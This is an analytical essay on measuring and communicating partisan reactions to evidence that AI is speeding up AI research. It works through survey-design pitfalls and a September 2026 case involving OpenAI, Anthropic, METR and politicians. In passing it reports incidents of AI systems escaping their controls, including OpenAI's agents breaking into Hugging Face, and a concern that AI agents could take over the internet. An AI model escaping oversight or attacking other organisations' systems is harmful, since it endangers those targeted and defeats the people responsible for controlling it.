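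Researchers sometimes run a statistical test for leftover effects from the first round and average the two rounds if it finds none. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that this is unsafe. Using data from an experiment of about 450 people, they lowered some of the second-round answers by 0.20 on a three-point scale to create a leftover effect, and the test failed to detect it. They still favour the two-round design where researchers have good reason to think that leftover effects are equal in both orders. That assumption is hard to defend for news about AI, so separate groups are better here.

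### Results that look like depolarization

The most common way to misread a well-run trial is probably to test the message in each party separately and compare which effects are statistically significant. Suppose, using numbers from Wheeler's (2025) blog post *The difference between models drive time vs fatality edition*, that a message raises belief by 0.5 points among Republicans and 0.3 among Democrats, each with a standard error of 0.2. The first effect is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.13), so a press release might announce that the message works only on Republicans. But the difference between the effects is 0.2, with a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, so it could easily be due to chance. Gelman (2005) wrote in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* that he had recently seen a leading political scientist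 make the same error in a talk.

The reverse error is to treat a non-significant change in the gap as proof that the gap stayed the same. In a trial of 3,100 people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 standard deviations either side of the estimate, or 7 percentage points on an evenly divided question, so an estimate of zero would be consistent with a message that widens the gap by 6 points. With 12,500 people, the interval extends about 3.5 points either side.

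Ceiling effects occur when people answer so near the top of a scale that they have little room to move. In the 2015 consensus experiment, 29% of the control group gave the highest possible score for wanting more action on climate change, so no message could have raised their answers. If Democrats start near the top, a message that works equally well on everyone will appear to work better on Republicans. Suppose it raises acceptance of a claim from 40% to 50% among Republicans and from 90% to 93% among Democrats. The gap shrinks by 7 points, but the odds of accepting the claim rise by about the same proportion in both parties, from 2:3 to 1:1 among Republicans and from 9:1 to about 13:1 among Democrats. The message did narrow the gap, but that doesn't show that it has special appeal to Republicans, or that it would narrow the gap on a question where Democrats start at 60%. Before the trial,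 the team should try out its questions and drop those that nearly everyone in one party answers the same way.

Testing many subgroups produces false discoveries. If a message has no effect on the gap in any of ten subgroups, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, jokes about a researcher who gets a disappointing p-value, splits the sample by the age of each participant's father, and obtains p = 0.048. Researchers running an AI trial might be similarly tempted to look separately at rural Republicans or at Democrats who use chatbots at work. The team should publish its main comparison in advance, then report every subgroup it looks at, including those where it finds no effect.

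Questions with nothing at stake also make messages look more effective than they are, since people can repeat a figure they have just read. *Why the effectiveness of simple messages about the scientific consensus* reports a reanalysis and a new experiment with 2,414 people in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, and concludes that researchers have probably overestimated the effect of consensus messages for this reason. It recommends measuring behaviour, such as steps people take against climate change.

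That advice is harder to follow for a message that only asks people to weigh evidence. A donation or petition would show how much people want action, and someone can accept that AI research is speeding up without wanting any. The team could instead pay a small bonus to people who correctly predict a measurement that an independent evaluator will publish within the year. This gives people a reason to say what they expect rather than what suits their party. But someone who thinks the evaluator is biased may predict a high figure without believing it is accurate, so the bonus should supplement the ordinary question.

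### A talk at Harvard

The Harvard Book Store and two university bodies held an event on AI risk in March 2026 that shows why a control group matters. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's answers changed.

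Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 filled in a survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, but the two surveys could be matched for only 89 people. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change, because people chose among ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

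Kestin and Soares conclude that such an event can meaningfully shift how people see the risk. That is plausible, because little else could have changed 29 people's minds within about an hour. But nobody answered the survey twice without hearing the talk, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answers just by thinking about the question again. Some may have felt they ought to agree with a speaker they had come to hear, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Half the audience is missing from the comparison, including 40 people who answered beforehand but not afterwards. If doubters were more likely to leave early, the real shift was smaller. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, which is a reason to want an independent repetition.

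The survey didn't record party, so it can't show how the talk affected the partisan gap. If, say, 80 of the 89 were Democrats, the talk could have raised the average while pushing the parties further apart. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93% already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The survey covered a forecast, so it didn't measure whether people accepted evidence of AI acceleration.

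A randomized experiment from the same months avoids some of these problems. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned Americans to read either neutral articles about AI or articles warning of catastrophe. The warnings substantially changed people's views, at least within the session. However, the researchers excluded anyone who failed a reading test taken after the articles. This removed 3 of the 100 people who read the warnings but 38 of the 200 in one of the neutral groups, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. A team testing an AI announcement should keep everyone it randomly assigns in the analysis, or give the reading test beforehand on a different text. The 97 people left in the warning group would also be far too few to compare results by party.

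### What to watch after release

No trial can reproduce what happens when politicians respond to an announcement, so the team has to keep asking the same question in the same words after release. Kestin and Soares show how hard it is to compare answers to different questions. They set their audience's 50% beside a median of 5% from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, but their question added the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. Nobody can say how much of the 45-point difference comes from the change in question rather than the change in respondents.

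At least two polls before release would show whether the gap was already moving. After release, a poll every month or two is probably enough. If each poll reaches 1,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats, the standard error on an evenly divided question is about 1.6 points for each party's figure, 2.2 for the gap, and 3.2 for the change in the gap between two polls. The margin of error on that change is about 6 points, and the polls would have an 80% chance of detecting a widening only if it reached about 9 points. Polling the same people each time would reduce the error, but the polls might lead them to pay more attention to AI.

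By the time a poll detects a gap that wide, much of the damage is done. Party cues in the news may give an earlier warning. Each week the team could count the stories about its evidence and record what share quote a Republican or Democratic politician, and whether the politician accepts the evidence, doubts it or talks only about policy. It should follow outlets popular with each party and keep a dated list of statements by party leaders. Software can do most of the counting, but a person should check a sample, because a politician may quote a finding to mock it. If politicians from one side start to dominate the coverage, the team can look for politicians on the other side who accept the evidence and ask its nonpartisan speakers to give more interviews.

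The team should write down before release what would make it stop. A rule for the polls described above might be:

> We will stop promoting this message if two polls in a row show the gap on our evidence question at least 7 points wider than before release, or if agreement falls by at least 5 points in one party and holds steady in the other.

The second condition catches cases where the gap narrows because the more convinced party loses confidence. It also allows for agreement to fall in both parties, as it should if an audit contradicts the finding. Requiring two polls reduces false alarms, since a team that checks every month for a year has a dozen chances to get an alarming result by luck.

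The polls can't show whether the message widened the gap, because something else may have done so, such as a president calling the evidence a hoax the same week. A team that pays to spread its message can learn more by starting in randomly chosen areas, as researchers did with the climate videos and the Trump vaccine advertisement. If the gap widens just as much in areas without the campaign, something else probably caused it, and stopping the campaign would leave the critics unanswered. Comparing areas requires samples at least as large as the trial's, so a small organization may have to rely on judgement.

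A public stopping rule could also encourage sabotage, because a politician who wanted to silence the message could attack it until the gap widened. The rule should therefore apply only to promotion, such as advertisements, interviews and events. The measurements, methods and corrections should stay online whatever the polls show. While the campaign is paused, the team can test a new speaker or new wording.

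## Worked case: the September 2026 evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026, two leading AI companies published evidence that AI was doing more and more of their research. Politicians were already arguing about AI, and within days the evidence was part of the argument. Four announcements and a research paper made claims about it:

| Date | Speaker | Claim about the evidence | Remedy attached |
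|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders | AI companies are losing control of their systems | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| 6 September | OpenAI | By its own measurements, it has an automated "research intern" | Require companies to track such progress in public |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic | AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI helps build AI | Slow down, and let outside evaluators into AI companies |
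| 17 September | Anthropic | Its AI system, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development | Publish such measurements regularly |
| 28 September | Chan and 21 co-authors | Productivity gains are not yet large enough to sustain an acceleration | Mandatory reporting, auditors and possible limits on speed |

### From a proposed ban to a White House accord

Sanders, a progressive independent from Vermont, proposed banning superintelligent AI before either company had published its figures. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the bill would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with forced dissolution. His office justified the bill by citing incidents in which AI systems had escaped their controls, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*,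 quotes him complaining about "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs."

Bernie Sanders had not yet released the text of his bill when NDTV published *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail*. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on 23 September, and by then they had added AI acceleration to their case. Their statement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, warns that AI models can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill would halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans. Casar also criticized Trump by name.

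OpenAI's evidence came with more qualifications. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. The company warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such figures. The number of experiments had risen, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power, which could explain some of the rise. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

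OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate piece at about the same time, calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, covered both in one story and mentioned the measurements and the slowdown in the headline.

The following Saturday, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave the acceleration as his first reason for slowing down and the Hugging Face incident as his second. He proposed that evaluators get access similar to employees', that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but didn't back any particular policy.

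Trump rejected the proposal within days. The Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and refused new rules. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." Both remarks are compatible with believing that AI research is speeding up, so a Republican who agrees with Trump about the dangers can still accept Anthropic's figure.

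Prominent Democrats moved the other way on policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 22 September Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and that a week earlier Governor Gavin Newsom of California had ordered a law on independent oversight to be implemented faster. But Sanders had attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, and some of the companies' employees endorsed his bill.

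Then, on 29 September, the Associated Press reported that Trump and several leading technology companies had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. Republicans who looked to the president for guidance had heard him dismiss the danger and, within about two weeks, seen him sign a safety agreement.

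### What the 26% measures

Anthropic reported that 26% of the measured work in August 2026 was at the level it calls "leads", up from less than 1% in February. At this level, AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the measured work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

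The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic reached the number:

1. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
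4. A separate Claude evaluator assigned the level of automation.

Claude therefore helped grade its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this risk and the lack of a standard method.

The headline figure depends heavily on the boundary between "collaborates" (AL3) and "leads" (AL4), because roughly 64% of the work was just below it. If a stricter judge moved a quarter of the AL4 work down a level, the figure would be about 20%. If a more generous judge moved a tenth of the AL3 work up, it would be about 32%. In either case the figure would still have risen from less than 1%, provided the judge applied the same standard in February.

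The figure also doesn't measure speed, although Ghaffary's article called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Its headline said Claude "drives" the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) kept the company's word in quotation marks, which at least suggests to readers that the word has a special meaning.

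### METR's check in November

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The evaluators had spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

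This is much better evidence of AI acceleration than the 26%, and it came out after the September papers that found the evidence on speed inadequate. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also warned that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

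Anthropic used its right to redact, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and defended them as a trade-off. The stated reason is plausible, since a list of what speeds up research would help competitors. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

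METR's team is easier to believe because it doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. The AI commentator Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi goes much further than METR and writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but said it lacked confidence in that conclusion because its view had changed several times during the assessment.

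### Judging the releases

OpenAI stated its evidence most accurately. It presented the figures as its own, called them preliminary and said what they left out. Amodei wrote that AI's ability to build AI was already the main driver of much faster progress and that this was starting to happen "across the industry", linking to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sixteen days later, Chan and colleagues described the progress of recent years as rapid but largely steady. METR's estimate has since supported much of what Amodei said about his own company, though Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. Readers in September had no independent measurement to check his claims against and had good reason to be cautious.

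The choice of speakers made that caution worse, because everyone who presented new measurements in the first three weeks worked for a company that stood to gain from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published on the day of the 26% report, Karpf (2026) argued that the industry shouldn't be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doesn't oppose regulation, so even people who might welcome Anthropic's evidence attacked the company. Alberto also lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the interpretations of Amodei's essay.

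Two of the attacks that communicators should expect, accusations of hype and of self-serving rules, had therefore appeared within a week. The third came in a different form from China's state-run *Global Times*, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies." The charge had some basis, because The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Americans worried about falling behind and Chinese readers worried about containment could reject the same essay for opposite reasons.

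Amodei's demand for a slowdown did the most damage to his message. It appeared in the same essay as his evidence, and Trump responded to the demand. Anthropic handled this better five days later, when it asked for no new law, but it still unnecessarily mentioned the possible slowdown in the opening paragraphs and said that the figures would probably shift if companies coordinated on pace "as called for by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei."

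The demand also changed how newspapers reported METR's result seven weeks later. Infobae reported in its headline that Anthropic had not put the brakes on AI, and ETV Bharat's headline paired the acceleration with the company's calls for a slowdown. The measurement might have been news in itself, but the coverage was about a company that wasn't following its leader's advice. Amodei would reply that he had called for coordination and never promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. That is a fair answer, but it is also about the company's conduct, so readers who follow the argument learn little about how fast AI is improving.

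Outlook India described the Hugging Face incident as a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, when in fact OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. This confusion also made the evidence about speed harder to follow.

### Why the polls can't assign blame

The September polls don't establish that Trump's reaction drove the parties apart. Public First and AP-NORC asked different questions, as described earlier, and neither asked whether people believed that AI was speeding up AI research.

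The events were also so close together that even a perfect measurement of the gap on 25 September couldn't separate their effects. Someone interviewed that day, during a midterm campaign, could have heard about the Hugging Face attack, Sanders's bill, Amodei's essay, the hoax remark and the 26%.

A pollster could have collected better data by interviewing a few hundred people every day from July to December and always asking the same question about the evidence. A jump in the gap between the parties in the days after Trump spoke would suggest that his remark caused it, while a steady increase that began in August would suggest another cause. The pollster would also need a comparison question unrelated to AI, because elections tend to push the parties apart on many things. Suppose the gap on the AI question grew from 3 points to 12 while the gap on the unrelated question grew by 4. About 5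 points of the increase on the AI question could then be attributed to AI news.

A third round of Annenberg's survey, with the same people and questions, could still show whether the parties' views on risk and regulation had separated since the summer. It couldn't show how belief in the evidence changed, because Annenberg hadn't asked about that. Researchers could isolate the effect of the hoax remark by showing it to a random half of a new sample and comparing the gap between the parties in each half. The result would probably understate the original effect, since many people will already have heard the remark.

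### An alternative release of the 26%

Anthropic could have had its figure checked and presented it with less politics. The draft below is written for mid-November, after METR's assessment, and assumes that outside reviewers have repeated the ratings. X stands for their result.

Anthropic estimates that its AI system, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic chose the tasks, and Claude rated them. Outside reviewers rated the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers and put the share at X%. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and could benefit from a high figure. The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure the speed of research. METR, an independent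 nonprofit, estimates that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as it was before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI caused most of the increase. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind this estimate, so other researchers can't fully check it. If AI keeps speeding up research, governments, employers and families will have less time to adjust. People who accept this evidence disagree about what to do.

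The 26% still needs an independent check, because METR's work measured something else. The finest level of Anthropic's list has only 378 categories, so two reviewers could each rate all of them. At 15 minutes per rating, that would take about 190 hours in total. The reviewers should publish how often they disagreed with Claude and with each other, particularly about the line between "collaborates" and "leads". They should also rate the February work by the same standard, since the rise matters more than the level. Anthropic may have to let them do this on its premises, as it did with METR.

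One of the reviewers should present the finding at the launch. A second speaker could be an academic who thinks the share of work reveals little about speed, and who can explain why METR's estimate did or didn't change her mind. A third might be the owner of a software firm who uses AI tools every day and opposes a slowdown. He can describe supervising an AI that does most of a task, and his presence would show that people can accept the evidence without supporting Amodei's remedy. Anthropic's scientists should be available to answer questions about the method. Amodei, Sanders and Trump should have no part in the launch.

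A separate document, presented by different people on a later date, could set out four policy options: rely on voluntary commitments, require companies to publish measurements like these, give outside evaluators permanent access, or limit how fast companies develop more capable AI. It should give the main argument for and against each option and leave out which politicians support it, since readers can easily find that elsewhere.

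**The prepared answers.** The release already admits that Anthropic has a financial interest, so the speakers need to say little more about hype. Two other questions are almost certain to come up, and they could answer them like this:

> *Hasn't the president called this a hoax?* He was talking about the dangers of AI. We are reporting how much research one company's AI does. People who disagree about the dangers can still agree on the amount.

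> *Won't this persuade America to slow down while China carries on?* We aren't proposing a slowdown. Anyone who wants the United States to stay ahead also needs to know how fast its companies are moving.

A page of further questions should cover the redactions, in terms as frank as McCandlish's.

Before release, the team should randomly assign Republicans and Democrats to read this draft, the same draft with Amodei's call for a slowdown added, or an unrelated text. It should then ask them whether AI has made AI research faster and, separately, whether government should limit the pace. Comparing responses to the two drafts would show whether the call for a slowdown makes Republicans less likely to believe the evidence. Each comparison between the parties needs a sample in the thousands, as calculated earlier, but a much smaller pilot can test whether people understand the text. If 30% of readers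 of Anthropic's wording think Claude works without supervision and 20% of readers of the draft do, about 300 readers of each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Another group should read the draft and then Karpf's argument about commercial motives. The one-month follow-up and stopping rule described earlier also apply to this group.

| Choice in the draft | What it rests on |
|---|---|
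| Giving the range of 1.3 to 3 times | Trials in which numerical uncertainty cost little trust |
| Keeping party leaders out of the launch | Trials of endorsements and party labels, mostly on vaccines and policies |
| Using nonpartisan speakers | Trials on COVID-19 plans, which measured support and not belief |
| Leaving out the remedy | Small trials on climate and crime, with more than one explanation |
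| Saying that people who accept the evidence disagree about policy | Judgement, with some support from one geoengineering trial |
| Including a speaker who opposes a slowdown | Judgement |
| Admitting Anthropic's financial interest first | Judgement; trials show only that exposing bias can hurt a source |
| Answering likely attacks in advance | Trials with mixed results |
| Waiting for outside reviewers | Judgement |

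The last choice is the hardest to defend. Waiting from 17 September until METR had reported would have taken seven weeks, and Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Someone who shares that worry won't want to wait that long for a better press release. Anthropic could have published the 26% in September, said plainly that nobody outside the company had checked it, and given a date by which somebody would.
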